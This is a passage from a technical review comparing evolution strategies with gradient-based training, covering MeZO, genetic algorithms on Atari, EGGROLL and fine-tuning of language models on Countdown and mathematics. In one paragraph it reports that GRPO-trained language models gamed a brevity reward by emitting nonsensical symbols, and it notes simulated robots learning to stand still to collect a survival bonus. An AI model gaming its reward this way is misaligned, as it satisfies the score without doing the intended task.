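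The number of directions that affect the score is called the effective dimension. Any amount of sideways movement in the other, flat directions is harmless. Malladi and colleagues make the effective dimension precise with the "local effective rank", r, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. If 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and a billion others are flat, r is 100. If each of those billion instead has a curvature of one millionth, r rises to 1,100, so very slight curvature can matter when enough directions have it. They prove that r replaces d in the slowdown, which becomes (r + N + 1)/N.

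The table applies this formula, counting one scoring per sample. (Mirrored pairs double the scorings.)

| Effective rank | Steps to match one gradient step, N = 30 | Total scorings, N = 30 | Steps to match one gradient step, N = 1,440 | Total scorings, N = 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 131 | 1.1 | 1,541 |
| 10,000 | 334 | 10,031 | 8 | 11,441 |
| 1 million | 33,000 | 1 million | 695 | 1 million |
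| 1.5 billion | 50 million | 1.5 billion | 1 million | 1.5 billion |

Malladi and colleagues tested the idea with a method called MeZO, which uses a single mirrored pair per step and moves the model along that one random direction. They fine-tuned language models with up to 66 billion parameters. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the best of three variants of MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for backpropagation, but a slowdown proportional to 13 billion parameters would have left no visible progress. Training only a small set of added parameters did not speed MeZO up much, which is further evidence that the raw parameter count does not determine the slowdown.

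They did not measure the effective rank r, because doing so for a large model would take too much computation. They assumed it was small, citing earlier work on the curvature of trained networks and on fine-tuning within fewer than 200 dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) had found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Morris and colleagues showed that a model can learn mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters. Intrinsic dimension and effective rank are different quantities, but both are small when few directions matter.

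All of this evidence concerns models that have already learned most of what they need. The theorem about r assumes that the model has already trained for many steps on something close to the new task. MeZO failed without the prompt, the wording that turns a classification task into the kind of text prediction the model had practised. Its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 89.6 to 51.9 per cent, close to guessing. The theory does not guarantee a small r for a network that starts from random weights and has to learn a language.

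### Thirty samples for seven billion parameters

In 2026 several groups tried to explain why evolution strategies with about 30 samples per step can fine-tune models with billions of parameters. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than the unperturbed centre model in step after step, yet the centre kept improving. A genetic algorithm that keeps only children better than their parents would have stopped improving at that point.

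The proposed explanation is that random perturbations in billions of dimensions all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Subtracting the average score removes most of this shared loss, and the remaining differences show which perturbations point slightly uphill. Averaging 30 perturbations preserves the uphill part and shrinks the sideways part by a factor of √30. Even so, in the idealized linear case, the centre moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill.

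The sideways movement lowers the centre's score by an amount proportional to the total curvature divided by N. Once N is large enough to make this drop small, adding more copies barely helps, and in the Sudoku runs the gain per step levelled off at around 30 copies. Dailey and colleagues also tried much smaller perturbations. More copies then beat the centre, but training was slower because the differences between scores were tiny compared with the noise. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked, but less well than using the weighted average.

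Dailey and colleagues work at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops this method. The lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) attributes the success of small populations to "low-dimensional curvature", the effective-rank argument again. Results from outside the lab fit this reasonably well. Ba and colleagues trained three sizes of the same model on school mathematics problems with 8 to 64 samples per step. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed at least 32 samples to keep improving, while the models with 1.5 and 3 billion did about as well with 16 as with 64. If the parameter count set the requirement, the larger models should have needed more samples.

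Even the need for 30 copies may come partly from how people set the method up. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) studied runs in which each answer is either right or wrong. Many programs rescale the scores in every step to a standard spread. With two copies, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, so a lucky difference of one correct answer moves the model as far as a real improvement does. Without rescaling, two copies were enough to improve capable models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, although Cho and Han do not claim that two will always be enough.

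*Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry and concludes that the sideways drift can make training unstable, so the search should be confined to a small set of directions relevant to the task. Dailey and colleagues judged their runs by the score on the training problems, which would not reveal damage to the model's other abilities. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), the estimate does approach the true gradient as models grow, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. Shrinking σ this fast keeps the total length of a perturbation from growing with the model.

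### What evolution strategies gain

The best-known practical benefit of giving up derivatives is that thousands of computers can share the work while exchanging almost no data. If every worker knows the random seeds used to generate the perturbations, each can recreate them all locally and only has to send its score. Workers that compute gradients normally have to send the whole gradient, which has as many numbers as the network has parameters. Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440, so 80 times the cores made training roughly 66 times faster.

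Recreating the noise takes extra computation, proportional to N × d. Salimans and colleagues found this computation minor in their runs, but Zhang and colleagues needed about 90 seconds per step to combine 10,000 perturbations of 3.27 million parameters on one processor. Perturbing only 5,000 parameters in each copy cut this to 1.4 seconds, but it meant using five times as many copies.

Evolution strategies also need little memory, because they can discard the intermediate values that backpropagation depends on. MeZO could train a 30-billion-parameter model on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while Adam, a common form of gradient descent, could train only a 2.7-billion-parameter model on the same hardware. Each step can be stored as a random seed and one number, so a record of the entire fine-tuning of a 66-billion-parameter model takes up less than 0.1 megabytes.

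The score can also be one without a useful gradient, such as accuracy, but a coarser score carries less information. When Malladi and colleagues had MeZO maximize accuracy directly, it classified film reviews almost as well as when it minimized a smooth measure of error (92.7 against 93.3 per cent), but it was far worse at sorting questions by topic (68.6 against 94.3 per cent).

In reinforcement learning, evolution strategies have another advantage over policy gradient methods, which reinforce the actions that lead to high rewards. A policy gradient method randomizes every action and then has to estimate which ones contributed to the final result. Salimans and colleagues show that in its simplest form, the variance of its gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions in an episode. An evolution strategy randomizes the parameters only once per episode, so its variance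 does not grow in this way. In the video game Pong, it learned about equally fast whether the program chose an action on every frame or only on every fourth. Policy gradient methods can reduce the variance by giving less weight to distant rewards or by learning to predict future reward, but either can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects.

### Which method is cheaper

When an exact gradient is available and fits in memory, backpropagation needs less total computation. Even with an effective rank of 100, the guarantee requires at least 100 scorings to match a gradient that takes as much computation as three forward passes. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a digit recognizer with an evolution strategy, said the extra computation was clearly unwarranted in supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct answer.

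Lower memory use can reverse this disadvantage in practice. MeZO took 32 times as many steps as backpropagation on a 30-billion-parameter model, but each step was 7.74 times faster and used an eighth as many GPUs, so the run needed about half the GPU-hours. Malladi and colleagues caution that this saving depends heavily on the implementation. They had not combined either method with newer techniques that reduce the memory backpropagation needs.

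The totals are closer in reinforcement learning, because the gradient method also learns from noisy scores. On Atari video games, Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy needed 3 to 10 times as much experience as a leading policy gradient method to match its final performance on most games, but only about a third as much computation per unit of experience. The evolution strategy should do better when episodes are very long, rewards arrive late and nobody has a good way to predict them.

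Elapsed time depends on how many processors are available. An evolution strategy can do more computation and still finish sooner if it can score all its copies at once, especially if a slow network would delay the exchange of gradients. The Atari runs used about as much computation as the published one-day runs of the policy gradient method, but took an hour on 720 processors. Extra processors stop helping once N is well above the effective rank, because the estimate is then nearly as good as an exact gradient and the remaining steps must still run one after another. With an effective rank of 100, going from 30 samples to 1,440 cuts the number of steps by a factor of four but multiplies total computation by almost twelve.

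## Neural networks trained from scratch by evolution

Researchers can't calculate in advance how many directions will matter to a network that starts from random weights, so they have to train it with evolution and compare the result with gradient training. The comparisons made before 2025 are out of date, because their networks and gradient methods are far behind current ones. But they still show which tasks suit evolution, and several of the tasks turned out to be easier than researchers had thought.

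### Small networks, 1989 to 2014

Montana and Davis made one of the earliest comparisons of genetic algorithms with backpropagation in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms* (1989). According to Mitchell's textbook, their network had 126 weights and classified underwater sounds as interesting or uninteresting. The genetic algorithm found better weights than backpropagation for a similar amount of computation. But they used the simplest form of backpropagation, and Mitchell warns that improved versions might have done better.

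Evolution had more lasting success on control problems, where nobody can supply the correct action at each moment. In pole balancing, a program pushes a cart left and right to keep the pole on top of it from falling. NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, evolves a network's connections along with its weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, NEAT had the best results on several versions of pole balancing in the early 2000s, ahead of the best-known reinforcement learning methods. Other evolutionary methods, including CoSyNE in 2006, also produced top results in those years. The networks were often orders of magnitude smaller than those in deep learning today.

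HyperNEAT, a successor to NEAT, could handle networks with more than 100,000 weights. It evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one, so the search has far fewer numbers to set. In 2014 Hausknecht and colleagues used it to play Atari video games, which had just become the standard test for DQN, a gradient method that learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. Salimans and colleagues later published the two sets of scores side by side. On the roughly 40 games that allow a direct comparison, HyperNEAT and DQN each won about half, often by large margins. HyperNEAT scored 25,275 on Centipede to DQN's 3,773, but only 2.8 to DQN's 304 on Breakout, where the player has to keep hitting a moving ball.

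### Evolution strategies on robots and Atari games

By the mid-2010s, many researchers thought evolution worked poorly for networks with more than about 10,000 parameters. They were surprised in 2017 when Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters or more.

On Atari, the evolution strategy was compared mainly with A3C, the policy gradient method used in the previous section's comparisons of data and computing time. With about the same total computation, the evolution strategy beat A3C's published scores on 23 of 51 games and lost on 28. It trained on a billion frames of each game, while A3C trained on 320 million. Again, the two methods did well on different games. The evolution strategy scored 1.27 million on Atlantis to A3C's 772,000, but 9.5 on Breakout to A3C's 552.

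They also trained simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They compared the evolution strategy with TRPO, a carefully tuned policy gradient method. The table shows how much experience the evolution strategy needed, as a multiple of what TRPO needed, to reach two stages of TRPO's progress.

| Task | To make 25% of TRPO's progress | To match TRPO's final score |
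|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 7.88 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the evolution strategy learned faster than TRPO at first and then fell far behind. One would expect this if random sideways movement does little harm early on but more once the robot's gait is good enough to spoil. The data don't establish that explanation, however, and the evolution strategy kept its advantage on Swimmer to the end.

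Some of the success came from adapting the networks to the method. When Salimans and colleagues perturbed an ordinary Atari network, the copies sometimes took the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores didn't show which perturbations helped. They solved this by normalizing the network's internal signals against a fixed set of reference images, which made it more sensitive to small differences between images. They found evolution strategies brittle without such changes.

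### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

An evolution strategy of this type estimates a gradient, so its success doesn't show that a genetic algorithm would also work. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tested a simple genetic algorithm on Atari games, using a network with over four million weights. As far as they knew, this was the largest network anyone had evolved with such an algorithm.

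The algorithm was very simple. Each generation had 1,000 networks, and the 20 with the highest game scores became parents. To make a child, the program copied a randomly chosen parent and added a little random noise to every weight. It did not use crossover. The program also tested each of the ten best networks in 30 more games, then carried the best one over unchanged. The extra games made it less likely to pick a network that had just been lucky.

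They ran it on 13 games and compared it with published results for DQN, A3C and the evolution strategy. As a further check, they tried pure random search, in which the program generates random networks and keeps the best. The table shows seven of the games. (Higher is better, including for negative scores.)

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | GA, 1 billion frames | GA, 6 billion frames |
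|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 | −5,541 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 | 1,422 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 | 2,255 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 | 850 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 | 814 |

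With a billion frames, the genetic algorithm beat each of the three other methods on 6 of the 13 games. It used five times as many frames as DQN but about a fifth of the computation, because DQN also runs backpropagation. Training took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with 7 to 10 days for DQN.

The random-search scores make this less impressive. Without any learning, random search beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. Some of its policies were quite sophisticated. On Frostbite, one random network jumped back and forth across moving rows of ice until it had built an igloo, went inside to collect the reward, and did the same on the next level. It scored a median of 3,170 over 200 games with varied starts, so its success didn't depend on one lucky sequence of moves. On Skiing and Venture, the best network in the genetic algorithm's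 first generation beat the fully trained DQN before any selection.

Policies that play these games as well as DQN must therefore be common among random networks. This is the easy case described earlier, in which even blind search succeeds. Petroski Such and colleagues concluded that many Atari games may be easier than they had seemed from the low scores of the leading methods.

The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, nine of them by a statistically significant margin, so selection did contribute. On Kangaroo it eventually scored ten times as much as random search. But on Assault and Seaquest it was only modestly better, and six times as many frames raised its scores by only 14 and 7 per cent. DQN scored five to seven times as much as the genetic algorithm on both games.

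Petroski Such and colleagues compared their algorithm with the original DQN, reasoning that they were also using the simplest version of a genetic algorithm. Later versions of DQN were much stronger, though the genetic algorithm still beat all of them on Skiing. Published scores for the same method can also vary widely. DQN scores 125 on Asterix in Salimans and colleagues' table and 4,359 in Petroski Such and colleagues' table. With the newer DQN scores, HyperNEAT would lose four of the six games it had won among these 13.

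The genetic algorithm did much worse at walking. It trained a network of about 167,000 weights to control a simulated humanoid, with 12,500 candidates per generation. It needed about 1,500 generations to pass the usual threshold, compared with about 100 for the evolution strategy. Overall, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times longer and ended up slightly worse. Petroski Such and colleagues could not explain the contrast with Atari. One possibility is that passable gaits are rare among random networks, so the search has to improve gradually. The evolution strategy would then have an advantage because it uses information from every copy of the network, while the genetic algorithm keeps only the best few.

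### A maze that rewards the wrong move

Petroski Such and colleagues also built a maze in which a robot's reward increases as its straight-line distance to the goal decreases, but heading straight for the goal leads it into dead ends. The genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy, DQN and a policy gradient method all failed to reach the goal. The same genetic algorithm succeeded when they replaced the reward with novelty, so that a network's fitness depended on how far its final position was from those that other networks had reached.

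Population methods can use novelty as the score with no other changes. However, this experiment compares two choices of what to reward, so it can't show that evolution explores better than gradient descent. Petroski Such and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient methods might also have solved the maze with added exploration techniques.

Unlike the genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy got stuck near a narrow corridor early in the maze in eight of ten runs. Petroski Such and colleagues think this happened because the strategy improves the average score of its perturbed copies. If most copies crash into the corridor walls, the average falls and the centre stays where it is, even though a few copies get through. A genetic algorithm can keep those few and discard the rest.

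### Walking without a neural network

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, asked whether the MuJoCo tasks needed neural networks. They removed the hidden layers, so each motor command was a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. For the humanoid, which has 376 readings and 17 joints, this took 6,392 weights.

They trained these linear policies with a simpler relative of the evolution strategy. This method tests mirrored pairs of perturbations and moves the centre towards the better member of each pair. They added three refinements: dividing each step by the spread of the scores, rescaling the sensor readings to a common range, and optionally ignoring the least promising perturbations. The table shows how many simulated time steps each method needed to reach the same score.

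| Task | Linear policy, random search | Evolution strategy | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 60,000 | 1.39 million | 4.59 million |
| Hopper | 2.00 million | 31.6 million | 4.56 million |
| HalfCheetah | 586,000 | 2.88 million | 5.00 million |
| Walker2d | 8.14 million | 37.9 million | 4.81 million |

The linear policies beat the evolution strategy on all four tasks and TRPO on three. On the humanoid they averaged a reward of over 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. Mania and colleagues estimate that their method used at least 15 times less computation than the evolution strategy, which had been the fastest competitor.

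Salimans and colleagues had earlier shown that an evolution strategy could train a large network to make a simulated humanoid walk, but walking in this simulator does not require a large network. Since 6,392 weights are enough, the task is a poor test of whether evolution, or the gradient methods that researchers had also tested on it, can set millions of weights that all matter.

The scoring was also flawed, because the simulator gives the humanoid five points for every time step it stays up. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points, and one that then falls forward at the end can earn more than 5,000. One earlier study had counted 2,500 points as success and another 5,280. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 and removed the bonus during training, because it had led their robots to learn to stand still.

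They were able to repeat each experiment with 100 random seeds, when three to six were normal. Their method succeeded in about 70 per cent of runs on most tasks but only 20 per cent on Walker2d, so luck could decide a comparison based on three runs. Linear policies also didn't win on every task. On HalfCheetah, a newer gradient method called soft actor-critic reached a reward of about 11,500 after ten million time steps, more than twice the linear policy's 5,024.

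### Digit recognition as a cleaner test

Supervised learning avoids many of these problems, since its scores contain much less noise. In the handwritten-digit experiment in the previous section, an evolution strategy performed nearly as well as gradient descent, even though its estimate of the gradient was very inaccurate. In a final run with several improvements to the method, Zhang and colleagues reached 99 per cent accuracy, higher than any previously published result for an evolutionary method.

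Two other measurements by Zhang and colleagues help explain why the evolution strategy could learn from an inaccurate estimate of the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent also moves in only roughly the right direction, because it computes each step from a few examples. The exact gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of just 39 per cent. They then added random noise to the exact gradient until it was as inaccurate as the evolution strategy's estimate. Training with this noisy gradient produced almost the same learning curve as the evolution strategy, even in its small fluctuations.

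With small perturbations, the evolution strategy behaved like gradient descent with extra noise, and its population gave it no further advantage. Scoring many more perturbed copies of the network would reduce the noise, but for a large network that used to take far too much computing time.

### EGGROLL: a million copies on one GPU

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, November 2025, revised 2026) introduced EGGROLL, an evolution strategy designed for graphics processors (GPUs).

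Running a neural network mainly means multiplying inputs by the matrices that hold most of its weights. A GPU does this efficiently when it can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many inputs. An ordinary evolution strategy gives every copy of the network its own randomly altered matrices. Only one copy uses each altered weight, so the GPU spends most of its time moving weights from memory.

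EGGROLL restricts the random changes to a simpler form. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, it draws a tall, thin random matrix A with m rows and r columns, and another, B, with n rows and r columns. The change to the weights is

E = (1/√r) × A × Bᵀ

where Bᵀ is B turned on its side. The number r is the rank of the change, and it can be as small as one. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so an ordinary perturbation needs 16.8 million random numbers. A rank-one perturbation needs 8,192.

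The program can compute the effect of E directly from A and B, without writing out E. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with A = (1, −1) and B = (2, 1). The full matrix E then has the rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1). For the input (3, 4), E changes the outputs by 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and by −10. The program gets the same result by first combining the input with B, which gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and then multiplying A by 10 to get (10, −10). On a large layer, this method takes thousands of times fewer operations than using the full matrix.

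The output of a perturbed layer is therefore the output of the unperturbed matrix plus a small correction. Every copy shares the unperturbed matrix, so the GPU can process the whole population together and then add each copy's correction. Sarkar and colleagues report that, for models with billions of parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than with an ordinary evolution strategy, and up to 91 per cent as fast as simply running the model on the same hardware.

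Such simple changes need not restrict what the network can learn. A single rank-one change can only move the weights in a rigid pattern, but the centre moves by a weighted average of all the changes. With 5,000 copies, that average can be any kind of change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that the error from using low-rank perturbations shrinks in proportion to 1/r, where r is the rank, and in their experiments a rank of one lost very little.

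### How small the noise must be

Sarkar and colleagues also proved the result mentioned in the previous section, that an evolution strategy's average update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights, d, grows, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A perturbation moves the whole network a distance of about σ√d, so if σ stays fixed as d grows, the perturbed copies are further from the centre and their scores become less informative about the slope there.

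Their proof requires the score function to be smooth only near the centre. Elsewhere it can have jumps, as long as it doesn't grow too fast. The value of 1/√d is 0.001 for a million weights and about 0.00003 for a billion.

If σ shrinks as 1/√d, the copies stay at a constant distance from the original network, and the update keeps some effects of the surface's shape. The effect of curvature cancels out because the noise is equally likely to point in opposite directions, but the effect of changes in curvature remains. If σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, the error can grow without limit. Sarkar and colleagues show that for cubic functions it grows in proportion to σ²d.

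EGGROLL needs a stricter condition because products of random numbers produce extreme values more often than ordinary noise does. How strict it must be depends on how quickly the curvature changes from place to place. Under one standard assumption about very wide networks, σ must shrink faster than d^(−3/4), but shrinking faster than d^(−1/2) is again enough under a more favourable assumption.

These theorems describe the average over infinitely many copies. They don't establish how many copies a real program needs, so they don't change the previous section's estimate of the noise. An evolution strategy that meets the condition moves in the same direction as backpropagation, but less accurately. It can still train networks that backpropagation can't, but it can no longer get past small dips in the score, because its copies are all too close together to reach the other side.

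### A language model evolved from random weights

In EGGROLL's most ambitious experiment, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, using a design that would be awkward for backpropagation. The model was a recurrent network with six layers and a width of 256 that read text one character at a time and carried a memory forward. All its weights were 8-bit integers (int8), which can take only 256 values. It had no separate activation functions, which normally let a network compute more than weighted sums, and relied instead on 8-bit results being cut off when they get too large.

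They trained it to predict the next character, using 16 sequences of text per step and population sizes from 2 to 1,048,576. The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to record each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and a model that gave every possible byte equal probability would score 8.

With the largest population, the evolved network reached 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation on the same amount of text per step. Both networks had six layers and a width of 256. The evolved network used around 180 times as many GPU-hours.

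This is a notable result for gradient-free training. The model learned stably from random weights, although its architecture has no useful gradients for backpropagation to follow, and even a million copies of it fit on a single GPU. But the comparison with the Transformer is weak. Sarkar and colleagues trained the Transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is known to work poorly for Transformers. People normally train them with Adam or a similar method that adapts the step size for each weight. The batch of 16 sequences was also small, which makes the gradient noisier than necessary.

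The two networks also differed in almost everything except depth and width. One was recurrent and used 8-bit integers, while the other was a Transformer that used 32-bit numbers. The gap of 0.18 bits could come from the architecture, the optimizer or the extra computation. Separating these would require training a comparable recurrent network with a well-tuned gradient method, and allowing that method the same GPU-hours to use on a bigger model, more text or repeated passes over the same text.

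Neither model was good at its task. In Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, people guessed the next letter of a text, and the results suggested that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. A model at 3.4 bits per byte has learned little beyond the most common letter patterns.

Sarkar and colleagues present the experiment as a way to use extra computation when text is scarce, which is fair because larger populations learned more from the same batches. Results from other gradient-free runs may not transfer so easily to pretraining. MeZO can fine-tune a pretrained model with billions of parameters using a population of two, but a population that size did much worse here than the large ones. A Transformer with six layers and a width of 256 usually has only about five million weights outside its vocabulary tables. So a small model trained from scratch benefited from populations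 thousands of times larger than the 30 copies that were enough for a pretrained model with seven billion parameters. This fits the idea that pretraining leaves few directions that matter, but the architectures and tasks are too different for a direct test.

### Sixteen reinforcement learning tasks

Sarkar and colleagues also compared EGGROLL with the ordinary evolution strategy on 16 reinforcement learning tasks, including simulated robots, grid worlds and puzzles. They tuned both methods separately for each task, then ran each method ten times with its best settings. All the networks had three layers of 256 units and started from random weights. EGGROLL did better than the ordinary strategy on seven tasks, about equally well on seven and worse on two, and it often took much less time.

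The experiment shows that the simpler perturbations do little or no harm on networks of this size. It mainly compares two evolution strategies, so it can't show how either compares with a well-tuned gradient method on larger problems.

### The claim of pretraining at 32 billion parameters

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) claim in *EA4LLM* to be the first to show that an evolution strategy can optimize all the parameters of a language model from the pretraining stage, in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. If the models had learned language well, this would overturn most of what the EGGROLL experiment suggests about how large a population pretraining needs.

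Each of the 1,000 training steps used 30 perturbed copies of the model. A copy's fitness was the average log-probability it gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), which is the usual goal of pretraining. The training text was up to 10,000 lines, each cut off at 256 tokens, for a total of at most about 2.6 million tokens, whereas companies train models of this size on trillions.

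Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily at every model size they tested. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, it fell further when they used more copies of the model or scored each copy on more text. They also found that models with four billion parameters or more needed less than a quarter of the memory that gradient training would take.

However, Liu and colleagues did not compare the loss with that of a gradient-trained model or report how well their models predicted unseen text. A falling loss is weak evidence by itself. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a model that guesses at random has a loss of about 11.9, and it can reduce this a good deal just by learning which tokens are common, without learning any grammar or facts. It is also unclear whether the models started from random weights. Liu and colleagues describe the work as pretraining and build the models from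 configuration files, which suggests random weights, but their summary of the algorithm lists "Pretrained LLM parameters" as its input.

The number of perturbations also limits what such a run can learn. Each step moves the model by a weighted sum of its 30 random perturbations. After 1,000 steps, the total change is a combination of 30,000 random directions, weighted using 30,000 scores, in a space with up to 32 billion dimensions. This may be plenty for adjusting a pretrained language model, because few directions matter then. It would be surprising if 30,000 scores were enough for a model that starts from random weights to learn a language.

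## Evolution strategies on language models that are already trained

An evolution strategy that tries thirty perturbed copies per step can improve a language model that gradient descent has already trained, but thirty copies are probably far too few to train one from random weights. Most recent claims that evolution works on billions of weights are about improving models that are already trained.

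The alternative to evolution strategies here is gradient-based reinforcement learning, usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or proximal policy optimization (PPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and makes answers that score higher than predicted more likely.

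### Thirty copies on Countdown

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted every weight of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 30 copies of the model per step. They released a first version of the paper in September 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Their method simplifies the evolution strategy described earlier by omitting mirrored pairs and adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Each copy always writes the most probable next token, so any difference between two copies' scores comes from their weights, not from random word choice.

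Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 25 from 2, 3 and 9 with 9 × 3 − 2. They compared the evolution strategy with five versions of PPO and GRPO. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before training | Weakest gradient version | Strongest gradient version | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
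| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 13.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outscored the gradient methods on all seven models, by 1 to 17 points. It used the same settings for every model, while the gradient methods were tuned separately for each one, though only over a small grid. But on five of the seven models, the weakest and strongest gradient versions differed by more than the evolution strategy's lead, so a better implementation of GRPO could plausibly close much of that lead.

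Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers, rewarding only brevity. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this reward by producing a few nonsensical symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without a penalty. At similar rewards (0.889 for the evolution strategy and 0.881 for GRPO), their output probabilities had also moved much less from the original model's, with a divergence of 0.27 compared with 1.38 for GRPO.

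They suggest that the evolution strategy resists such exploits because it improves the average score of many slightly different copies of the model, and an exploit that works for one set of weights often fails for similar ones. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one reward.

The evolution strategy's results also varied less between runs. Qiu and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the reward over four runs was 15.5 times as high for GRPO. That figure matches the ratio between the highest standard deviation for a GRPO setting in their table (0.062) and the lowest for an evolution setting (0.004). GRPO's average standard deviation over all the listed settings is about nine times the evolution strategy's.

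### Stronger opponents in mathematics

Countdown is a narrow puzzle, and few people have tuned gradient methods for it. Mathematics is a harder test because several groups have published models they carefully trained with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of competition problems, saved three versions, and compared them with three of these published models. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

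| Test | Before training | SimpleRL-Zero (GRPO) | OpenReasoner-Zero (PPO) | Oat-Zero (improved GRPO) | Evolution strategy, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 to 33.3 |
| Minerva Math | 8.8 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 to 33.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 41.9 | 39.7 to 41.2 |
| AMC | 43.4 | 53.0 | 42.2 | 62.7 | 54.2 to 62.7 |
| MATH500 | 53.0 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 76.6 to 80.6 |
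| Average | 26.5 | 45.1 | 40.8 | 49.6 | 45.6 to 48.3 |

Evolution strategies don't have the clear lead here that they had on Countdown. Oat-Zero has the highest average, and the three evolved versions are close behind. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which the evolved versions solved between 6 and 10. The comparison is also inexact because OpenReasoner-Zero was trained on different problems. Still, a very simple evolution strategy almost matched models that specialists had refined for this purpose.

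Qiu and colleagues then tried two kinds of puzzle that the original models could hardly solve. Accuracy rose from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, which requires finding the rule behind a few example grids, and from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent on Sudoku. They report no results for gradient-trained models on either puzzle, so these results show that evolution can produce large gains but not that it beats gradient-based training. The developers' summary of the harder tasks, Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), calls the method competitive in mathematics and does not claim that it replaces reinforcement learning everywhere.

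### EGGROLL with thousands of copies

Qiu and colleagues test each copy on many questions because loading a new set of weights takes time. EGGROLL, which uses low-rank perturbations, can give every answer its own perturbation with little overhead. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* includes several fine-tuning experiments that do this.

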